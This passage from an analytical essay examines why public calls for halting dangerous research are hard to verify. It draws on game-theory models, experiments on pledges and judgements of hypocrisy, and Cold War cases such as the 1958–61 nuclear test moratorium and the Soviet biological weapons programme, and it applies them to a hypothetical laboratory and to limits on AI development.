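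*Reducible costs* are paid at the start but can be recovered through later conduct. Tarn could place money with a third party and get it back if it ran no experiments for two years. CSET's AI example is investing in models whose inner workings are easier to interpret, which costs money now but can bring returns later.

The four differ greatly in how well they would expose a cheat. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 points. If an expensive audit would persuade Brack to restrain, a sincere Tarn would gain 2 points by moving from a race to a joint halt, while an insincere Tarn would gain 3 by moving from a race to racing alone. The insincere Tarn would therefore pay more for the audit. Patell and Guest argue that aggressive states likewise have more to gain from appearing restrained, so they will willingly accept any cost that does not depend on what they do later, whether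 a sunk cost or an instalment.

A deposit works better because Tarn loses it only by cheating. If Tarn forfeits a deposit worth 2 points when it races while Brack restrains, it gets 3 points for racing alone instead of 5. That restores the original table, in which 2/3 confidence that Brack will restrain is enough for Tarn to restrain too. If Tarn gets the deposit back when Brack races first, the deposit also enforces the conditional commitment in the director's letter.

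The deposit must still be larger than what Tarn would gain by cheating, and Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible when the prize is very large. If powerful AI made a country vastly richer, a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial by the time it had to decide whether to cheat. Reputation has the same weakness, because a dominant country might no longer care what others thought of it, and its voters might forgive a broken promise to foreigners. A company's customers might do the same if it brought them a better product. The official who made a promise may also have left office before anyone can test it, and the successor may want different things.

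Preparation is also a costly signal. A country that mobilises its troops in a crisis spends money and becomes readier to fight, so its opponents take the mobilisation seriously. Tarn's purchase order is more like a mobilisation than the letter is. Brack can reasonably give the order more weight, though it does not show why Tarn placed it.

### Why hidden preparation is hard to police

Inspections should solve much of this problem. Suppose that Tarn and Brack have agreed to a halt, and that keeping the agreement is worth 4 to Tarn while racing alone is worth 5. If Tarn races in secret and Brack finds out in time, Brack will race too, leaving Tarn with 2. If Brack's chance of finding out in time is *q*, secret racing is worth an average of 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, to Tarn. This equals 4 when *q* is 1/3, so inspectors who would catch one cheat in three in time are enough to remove the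 temptation, even if neither laboratory trusts the other.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) prove a similar result for two states, one of which might secretly arm. If inspections revealed only whether that state was arming, the two could always reach an agreement that left both better off, without needing perfect inspections, however tempting it was to cheat. Yet countries have rarely agreed to limit their weapons.

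Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors see too much. A visit to a military base to check for banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that their side exploits what it has learned, and sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. At Tarn, inspectors from Brack who opened the freezers would also see unpublished virus sequences. Brack's payoff from an open race is 2. If the sequences raised it above 4, Brack would leave the agreement.

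Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War is a reason to be cautious about treating secrecy as proof of guilt. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow its government. Outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding weapons, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on arms limits without inspections. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count.

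These examples do not show how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that their three cases, which include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries, but they find only that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each. An offer of inspections can also be self-serving. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal would have given the United States a great deal of intelligence when the Soviet Union's security depended on hiding its weakness.

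Policing is harder still when dangerous work looks like ordinary work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and on how widely armies and economies use them. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology reveals secrets about many other things. Where both problems occur, they expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail. They place five cases there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Tarn also works in biotechnology, and its cabinets would look the same whether it used them for vaccines or for the halted experiments.

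Either difficulty is more manageable alone. Civilian nuclear plants can produce material for bombs, but they are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so many countries let them in. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft and rejected American demands to inspect both. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States stopped asking for those inspections. The pattern is persuasive, but Vaynman and Volpe did the ratings of the technologies themselves, after the negotiations had ended, and some of their categories contain very few cases.

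Limits on AI seem hard to verify because the same chips can train a medical model or a weapons model, and businesses and armed forces use AI for many purposes. Patell and Guest note that verifying a limit would involve checking known models and making sure that no secret ones exist. Searching for secret models could require tracking much of a country's computing power.

Secret progress also makes racing more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. A company that uses its best model internally for months before announcing it hides its capabilities in this way, whatever its reasons.

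Verification may not be enough if the response to a violation comes too slowly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines under which kind of agreement between two blocs defecting first would least increase a bloc's chance of winning the race, and warns that agreements relying on verification alone could become unstable. It discusses chips with built-in limits on their use, but Patell and Guest report that these might take several years to develop.

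Ordinary preparation can also weaken a pause without breaking any of its rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The more chips a country has, the faster it could advance in secret, so its rival has less time to respond and needs closer monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and one country starts six months behind. That country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months, or after about 32 if it costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making.

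Gan chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast. They include only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman also count the secrets that inspectors might learn, and including those would probably make the agreement fail sooner.

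## Experiments on pledges and on judgements of hypocrisy

Many people keep their word even when it costs them money and nobody would find out. If Tarn's director were purely self-interested, she would instead treat any promise that nobody could enforce as non-binding. Experimenters have measured how many people keep their word in such cases, and how harshly onlookers judge people whose words and conduct differ.

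### Pledges in a group

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each country pledges what it will do about its emissions, and the others review its pledge and its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such reviews change behaviour. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, put them in groups of five, and did not mention the climate to them.

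Each student in a group of five got five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points.

Beyond that point, a red chip cost its owner €1 and brought her €0.45 on average (€0.05 plus 2% of €20), but it brought the group €2.25 in total. Including the €19 that the researchers had provided to cover losses, each student would take home €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything. The students therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, as Tarn and Brack did when racing alone was worth 5.

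The students first proposed targets for their group, and the median became the target. Each then pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The students contributed in two rounds and could see after the first what the others had given. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either just after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

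In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Reviews clearly raised what students said they would do. The average proposed target was about 79 chips without a review and about 92 when the review came just after the pledges or at the end. Students pledged more when the target was higher.

The effect of reviews on what students gave was less certain. Contributions were 19% higher with a review at the end than without one, and the average chance of the €20 loss fell from 84% to 62%. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if reviews had no effect. The other two kinds of review made no clear difference.

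Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that reviews are more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions. The statistical tests support this, but the 19% rise in contributions is proportionally about as large as the rise in proposed targets. Each version had only nine or ten groups, and their contributions varied widely, from 25 to 95 chips in the version with a final review, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on contributions.

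The pledges were informative mainly when they were low. With one exception, students who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. Six groups contributed so little that they were certain to lose the €20, yet they had pledged an average of 74.5 chips per group. First-round contributions were a better guide, partly because they counted towards the total. Members of the eleven most successful groups gave an average of 12.6 chips each in that round, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that failed.

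The grades show how an audience's reaction to a pledge can change. Just after the pledges, students gave better grades to those who had pledged more. After the first round, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, among students who had contributed equally, those who had pledged more tended to get worse grades.

### A promise to one person

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) found that communication had a much clearer effect on cooperation. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game once. Player A could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and A $12, unless the die showed a one, in which case A got nothing. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

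In some sessions, B could first send A a written note saying anything B liked. The share of Bs who chose to roll was 44% without notes and 67% with them. Charness and Dufwenberg repeated the comparison but paid each player $7 if A ended the game, which made trusting B less attractive. Fewer Bs rolled overall, but notes still raised the share from 25% to 49%.

Across both comparisons, 79% of the Bs who promised in their notes to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but did not. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of a promise, because people who already intend to cooperate may be more willing to promise to. The comparison between sessions with and without notes avoids this problem.

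In another version A wrote the note instead, with no clear effect on B: 39% of Bs rolled, compared with 44% when nobody could write. Who writes the note matters for Tarn because its director spends most of her letter asking other laboratories to hold back, as A might ask B to roll. Her only promise about Tarn's own conduct is her conditional commitment.

The two experiments tested different things, so they do not contradict each other. All of Barrett and Dannenberg's students made pledges, so the experiment could show what grading added to pledging but not what pledging did by itself. Charness and Dufwenberg compared people who could write to their partners with people who could not.

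The promises also differed in how risky they were to keep. B knew that rolling would cost exactly $4 and did not have to worry that anyone else would break a promise. A student in a group of five could contribute all her chips and still lose €20 because the others had held back. Students gave about 0.8 more chips for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average, but only about 0.3 more for each extra chip they had pledged themselves. Students who were willing to cooperate gave less in the second round after seeing others give little in the first. Tarn is more like one of these students than like B, because it needs six competitors to stop.

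Pledges can still help groups under other rules. In an experiment published in 2021, a simplified form of pledge-and-review bargaining made groups more efficient in every setting the researchers tried. They suggest that it let people who were willing to cooperate if others did the same learn, without risk, whether their partners were willing too.

### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty when they let others down, so they try to do what others expect of them. They asked each B to guess how confident the As who trusted their partners had been that Bs would roll. In the first set of sessions with notes, Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average and Bs who cheated guessed 45%. But people who cheat may also tell themselves afterwards that nobody expected better of them.

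Another possible explanation is that the students wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove concern about what an onlooker would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which makes that explanation unlikely.

People may keep promises for reasons other than, or in addition to, guilt about disappointing others. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate this guilt from a preference for keeping one's word. Changes in what people thought others expected could not account for the effect of promises, so he concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake.

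Both explanations depend on an individual's motive, so the result is hard to apply to an organisation. Tarn's director may feel bound by her letter, but the head of research, who ordered the cabinets, made no promise.

### Why onlookers dislike hypocrites

Most people would probably think worse of Tarn if they read the letter and then saw the purchase order. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that people dislike hypocrites for misleading them rather than for being inconsistent. When someone condemns an act, listeners assume that the speaker does not do it, so a hypocrite's condemnation is a false signal about the hypocrite's own conduct.

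Five studies support this account. The first two found that condemning an act makes a speaker seem moral, and does so more convincingly than saying "I don't do that". In the third, 451 people read short stories about someone who did something mildly wrong in private. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, Becky says this is wrong, says she doesn't do it herself, or has no reply recorded. She then goes home and downloads music illegally.

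Participants rated the characters on qualities such as trustworthiness and honesty. On average they gave 44.8 points to characters with no recorded reply, 36.2 to those who lied directly and 32.1 to those who condemned what they later did.

A later replication of the third study with 338 people found the same order, with averages of 46.7, 36.1 and 34.6. This time the small gap between liars and hypocrites could easily have been due to chance, though the replication had too few participants to detect a gap of the original size reliably. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that people think worse of a hypocrite than of someone who does the same thing and says nothing, but weaker that they think worse of a hypocrite than of a liar.

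### What changes when the speaker admits it

The fourth study is the most relevant to a dual track. It added "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants did not judge them negatively. In the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, Jordan says that people saw them as no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet. If inconsistency were the problem, people should dislike honest hypocrites as much as ordinary ones, because their words and conduct conflict just as much.

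The fifth study found that the admission has to concern the act itself. Hypocrites who confessed to some unrelated wrong got no such forgiveness.

If organisations are judged in the same way, disclosure could change how people see Tarn even if its conduct stayed the same. Suppose the director's letter had also said that Tarn would order sealed cabinets in case the halt failed. Readers might still have objected to the cabinets, but the letter would not have suggested that Tarn was making no preparations. Admitting to an unrelated fault, such as once filing its waste reports late, would not have helped.

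An admission can also backfire, depending on what the speaker admits. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. Participants penalised speakers more for saying "It is sometimes okay to lie" and behaving accordingly than for taking an absolute stand for honesty and failing to live up to it. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers suggest that this helps explain why hypocrisy is so common.

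The two findings are probably compatible. An honest hypocrite upholds the rule and admits to breaking it, while someone who says that lying is sometimes acceptable weakens the rule. A director who hedges may have to say that Tarn should do the experiments if others resume them, which is closer to weakening the rule. Nobody in these studies judged a laboratory, but if the pattern holds for laboratories, even a sincere director has a reason to leave the cabinets out of her letter. Telling the public about them would hurt her, although telling Brack would help, since Brack might otherwise suspect a head start. Her silence is therefore only weak evidence that she opposes the halt, but people who discover the cabinets later will probably feel deceived.

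### Judgements of companies

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) gave consumers information about a firm whose statements on social responsibility conflicted with its behaviour. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when the statement came first. On this evidence, Tarn would have looked less hypocritical if it had ordered the cabinets on 3 March and published the letter on 20 March. It would still have been on a dual track, because the cabinets were due to arrive during the halt it was asking for.

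A statement made beforehand may do more damage because it leads people to expect better behaviour. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* reports two experiments in which someone expressed guilt or shame about an act and then repeated it. Participants judged the person more hypocritical after guilt than after shame, perhaps because they take guilt as a sign that someone will change. But when asked directly how much change they expected, they gave similar answers for both emotions, so this explanation is uncertain.

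People can also see hypocrisy in a company that has not deceived anyone. According to *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, the impression can come from deceptive practices or merely from inconsistent behaviour. A public outcry over Tarn's cabinets would therefore show that people had noticed a mismatch, but would not help to establish why Tarn ordered the cabinets.

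Some evidence suggests that these judgements affect what people buy. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with data on 3,308 firms over ten years, and reports that consumers buy less from firms that falsely claim to be socially or environmentally responsible. The sales data make it less likely that people object only when a researcher asks for their opinion. But these firms made false claims about their own conduct. Consumers might react differently to a firm that asks for limits on a whole industry, because it may have said nothing false.

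### What the experiments leave out

A player B who kept a promise gave up only $4, while a company that stops developing its main product could lose its business. Higher stakes would probably make people break more promises, although the director of a large organisation, unlike an anonymous student, has a reputation to protect.

The games were also short. Player B could cheat without A knowing, but only had to keep a promise for less than an hour. Tarn's halt lasts two years, during which its staff and competitors could change, and each new budget would give it another chance to break its promise.

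Participants in the hypocrisy studies also knew exactly what had happened, because they read within a few sentences that Becky had condemned illegal downloads and then downloaded music. People who read Tarn's letter would not see the purchase order unless someone leaked it or an archive released it years later, and even then they might disagree about what the cabinets were for.

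## State weapons programmes behind public support for limits

Much of what Cold War governments did while publicly calling for arms limits became known only decades later, from declassified files and defectors. These sources now cover two cases well enough to compare officials' public promises with their preparations: the halt in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961, and the Soviet biological weapons programme after the international ban of 1972.

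### The promises behind the test moratorium

By the late 1950s, people in many countries feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified papers published by the National Security Archive.

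At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three countries agreed to start negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October, and all three, including the Soviet Union, carried out more tests before that date.

The promises to stop testing soon became looser. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from any obligation, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt to 31 December, and Time reported that Moscow had replied that it would not resume testing until another country did. On 29 December Eisenhower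 said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire in two days. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance.

The formal commitment therefore lapsed on 31 December 1959. For the next twenty months, the United States was bound only by its promise to give notice before resuming tests, while the Soviet Union had promised not to resume first. It was arguable whether the Soviet promise still applied after France, an American ally that had not joined the moratorium, began testing in 1960.

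Eisenhower had several reasons for wanting a halt to testing. In 1954 he had complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In August 1958 he told a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, that continued testing offered only the prospect of an endless arms race. A halt would also suit whichever country was ahead, and in March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. State Department analysts suspected that Moscow had a similar motive, since a test ban would let it stop other countries getting the bomb without giving up much itself.

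The American government was also divided. The AEC and the Pentagon pressed throughout for more tests, while the State Department and the president's science advisers mostly wanted to keep negotiating.

One episode from the talks suggests that a change of position need not mean bad faith. In January 1959 American officials told the other delegations that, according to new data, underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had agreed the previous summer. Secretary of State Dulles predicted that Moscow would see this as a breach of faith, and by November one adviser reported that many people thought the United States was looking for a way out of the talks. Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error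 for several years. The documents suggest an honest mistake, although John McCone, the AEC's chairman, quickly used the figures to argue for permitting underground tests.

### The Soviet decision to resume

In the summer of 1961 both governments were preparing to test again. At a meeting of senior American officials in May, scientists and defence officials felt that the country "could not afford not to move forward" because it did not know what others would do. Tarn's director would reason the same way if she doubted that Brack would hold back. On 27 July President Kennedy decided to begin preparing for tests, which would take place no earlier than 1962. A few days later he told the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume testing "fairly soon", but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. In late August his negotiators were still offering concessions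 in Geneva.

The usual dating of the Soviet decision to resume testing comes from a secret estimate that US intelligence agencies completed a week after the tests restarted. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published it as *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961). The analysts judged that Soviet leaders had decided "probably in late July", after many months of contingency preparations at the test sites. Soviet commanders wanted to develop antimissile weapons, among other things, and the crisis over West Berlin gave the leadership a political reason to look tough. The analysts also thought that in the spring Moscow had expected the United States to resume first, which would have let the Soviet Union follow without taking the blame. By July or August this looked unlikely.

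Moscow announced its decision to resume testing at the end of August 1961 and exploded the first weapon on 1 September. American experts put its yield at 100 to 150 kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT). After the third Soviet test, on 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. He wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the Atomic Energy Commission had nothing large ready, and its test on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. The UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, equal to 50 million tons of TNT, but it did so on 30 October. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

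The Soviet Union had promised not to test first, and getting test sites ready did not break that promise. Preparations that leaders would use only if the United States resumed testing were hedging, and Kennedy was hedging too. Kennedy's White House said the Soviet decision to resume testing showed the "complete hypocrisy" of Soviet talk about disarmament, but that charge is too simple for the months before July. If the estimate is right, however, Soviet leaders decided in late July to test first and did not withdraw their promise for another month, which hedging does not adequately explain. In September a Soviet diplomat defended the decision as a reaction to Kennedy's military build-up and to the larger number of American tests. This might explain why Soviet leaders changed their minds, but not why they kept quiet about it.

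The visible sign at the time was in the negotiations, where from about March 1961 Soviet diplomats withdrew earlier concessions and showed little interest in a treaty. American officials noticed, but they seem to have worried less about preparations for large, openly announced tests than about the possibility that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. When Kennedy's advisers discussed secret testing in April, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, said that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck. A scientific panel that summer could not determine whether such tests were taking place.

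American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately, confirming that testing had resumed. A week later, analysts could still offer only probable answers about the motive and the date of the decision.

### Experiments that Los Alamos did not count as tests

The United States had also been working in secret on the safety of its nuclear weapons. These weapons contain ordinary high explosive, and their designers wanted to be sure that setting it off by accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two scientists at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, reported that several weapons in or about to enter the stockpile might fail this standard. The military stopped producing some of them and restricted how crews handled them. Designers would normally have settled the question with a nuclear test, but the moratorium ruled that out.

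*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos report, describes how the laboratory instead proposed, on 26 August 1959, a series of explosions using so little nuclear material that they would release almost no nuclear energy. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the work was honest and that the president understood its full implications. Eisenhower approved the proposal. Officials decided not to announce the experiments but had an announcement ready in case they needed one. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December 1959 stated that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

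Los Alamos carried out the first experiment underground on 12 January 1960, twelve days after the formal commitment had lapsed. It carried out 35 in all, and the Livermore laboratory ran a smaller number in Nevada. Eisenhower had approved them on the understanding that none would release nuclear energy equivalent to more than a pound of high explosive. Most of the early ones released no more than about a thousandth of that limit. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound.

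Thorn and Westervelt make a reasonable case that these experiments were not tests. No government had officially defined a nuclear explosion, so they propose defining it as one that releases at least as much nuclear energy, weight for weight, as high explosive does. None of the 35 experiments came close. Such experiments could not contribute much to the design of new weapons, but they did make existing ones safer. After a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain, the high explosive in one of its bombs detonated without a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely if Los Alamos had not modified that type of weapon. Even Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of testing, agreed that the experiments were not bomb tests, although he wrongly thought they had released no nuclear energy.

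The government that wanted the experiments also decided what counted as a test, and did so after the moratorium had begun. Thorn and Westervelt acknowledge that no policy on very small explosions existed when it started. On 7 August 1961 Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, about two thousand times the original one-pound limit, according to *August 1961*, the Office of the Historian's list of declassified papers. No experiment approached the new limit before the Soviet Union resumed testing. In the late 1970s the Carter administration decided that a comprehensive test ban should still allow experiments of up to 100 pounds.

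The experiments also left the United States better prepared to test. Less than a year into the moratorium, many of the laboratory's testing specialists had moved to other work. The new programme brought a team together again and, in Thorn and Westervelt's account, restored some of the capability needed to resume underground testing promptly. The programme was therefore internal preparation, whether or not the experiments were tests. It differed from the purchase of Tarn's cabinets because Eisenhower had a pressing safety reason for it, unrelated to racing anyone.

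Outsiders had one clue, Eisenhower's statement on 29 December 1959 that the United States would continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation". This was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean work with computers and test tubes. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's former science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a memoir in 1976, sixteen years after it began. Thorn and Westervelt's detailed account followed eleven years later. Most of the officials who argued over small explosions under Carter did not know that the debate drew on these experiments.

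The secrecy is harder to defend than the experiments. If the United States had disclosed them, the Soviet Union could have objected, asked to observe or claimed the same exemption. American officials would probably have been alarmed to discover Soviet scientists secretly running the same experiments and calling them safety work.

### Readiness declared in the open

The talks on a complete test ban failed largely over inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position", which fits the theory that inspections reveal too much. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a limited treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

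By then the United States no longer wanted to rely on an informal halt to testing. In January, Kennedy (1963) had said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that his government was keeping its ability to test and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued that American superiority depended on testing in every environment. The treaty would have failed if they had opposed it in the Senate, and they supported it only once the White House agreed to their conditions on testing and monitoring.

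In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, dated 10 September, Kennedy (1963) promised to continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently", maintain strong weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume the banned tests if another country broke the treaty. He released the letter the next day. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

In the letter, the government openly described its preparations for the same tests it had just agreed to give up. Anyone could read what the preparations were and what would trigger their use, including Soviet leaders, who could see that breaking the treaty would gain them only a short lead. In the earlier experiments, people forgave speakers who admitted to doing what they condemned, and Kennedy's openness may have helped him in a similar way, at least with senators.

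France and China refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty and called it superpower hypocrisy. Their criticism of its scope had some merit, because the treaty allowed countries with a large lead to continue testing underground, which was more expensive. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with ending atmospheric tests by the superpowers, but they also think it helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Openly supporting limits while continuing to develop weapons avoids deception, but the arrangement may still favour whoever designed it.

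### A banned programme under civilian cover

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) traces the programme from the 1920s. In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but permitted research on defences against them. The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme at the time, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of that book.

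Moving the work into civilian institutions made it easier to hide. From the mid-1970s much of it took place in Biopreparat, a large research organisation that officials presented as civilian. According to a 1992 American memo based on the accounts of former Soviet participants, the government moved weapons research into existing civilian institutes and created new ones, all under Biopreparat's direction. A review of the book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly puts the total at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff across research centres, ministries and agencies. Because the convention allowed defensive work, a visitor could not have proved a violation just by seeing scientists study dangerous microbes.

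In testimony to Congress published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg described a campaign by Soviet officials, begun in 1949, that falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world. The accusations continued after the convention. This was hypocrisy in both of the philosophers' senses, because the Soviet Union pretended to respect a rule and condemned others for breaking it.

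One of the Soviet Union's motives may have been less cynical. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but American intelligence operatives then spread false stories that convinced Soviet leaders it was continuing in secret. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have led to the large expansion of Soviet anthrax production. If so, some Soviet leaders believed they were matching a secret American programme. This would not excuse the violation, because the convention banned the weapons whatever other countries did. But lying about one's own preparations can create the threat one is worried about, just as Brack may start to race if it misunderstands Tarn's cabinets.

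### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The clearest outward sign of the programme was an accidental anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979. It happened in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological facility called Compound 19.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, reconstruct how outsiders learned of the accident. In October a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany printed a short report of a germ accident. This prompted American analysts to go back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, where they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the defence minister. Even then, the CIA concluded in its first report, on 15 October, that there was too little evidence to blame biological weapons. By early 1980, as more accounts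 arrived, the agencies thought the most likely explanation was an accidental release of anthrax from the facility.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention but presented itself as the treaty's defender. In March 1980 its news agency, Tass, published an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of undermining the convention.

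The official Soviet account persuaded some well-qualified people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the intelligence. He had several reasons to doubt the American account. The doctors' reports were mostly second-hand and did not mention the intestinal form of the disease, which that account implied should also have occurred. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Anthrax was already present in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The same intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, found no good evidence for it. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings Meselson had arranged in the United States.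 He called their explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

He was wrong about Sverdlovsk, but his method is hard to fault. He gave little weight to anonymous sources and to accusers who had recently been mistaken, and he asked to visit the site, which the Soviet government refused. The intelligence analysts relied more on how the authorities had behaved, which turned out to be the better guide. The authorities had, for example, used soldiers to manage a supposedly ordinary outbreak and tried to hide what disease it was.

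Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and sent a second expedition the next year. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone from the facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that an escape from the facility had caused the deaths.

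It therefore took fifteen years to settle the question, although American analysts had answered it correctly within about a year. Even then, the map showed where the anthrax had come from, but not why the facility had it. Meselson's estimate of the amount released was small enough that the facility could have been doing permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought far more must have been released, and people who had worked in the programme later said that staff at a production plant had failed to replace a filter.

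### Defectors and an incomplete admission

Witnesses established the purpose of the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. The Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme, though many scientists had thought them exaggerated.

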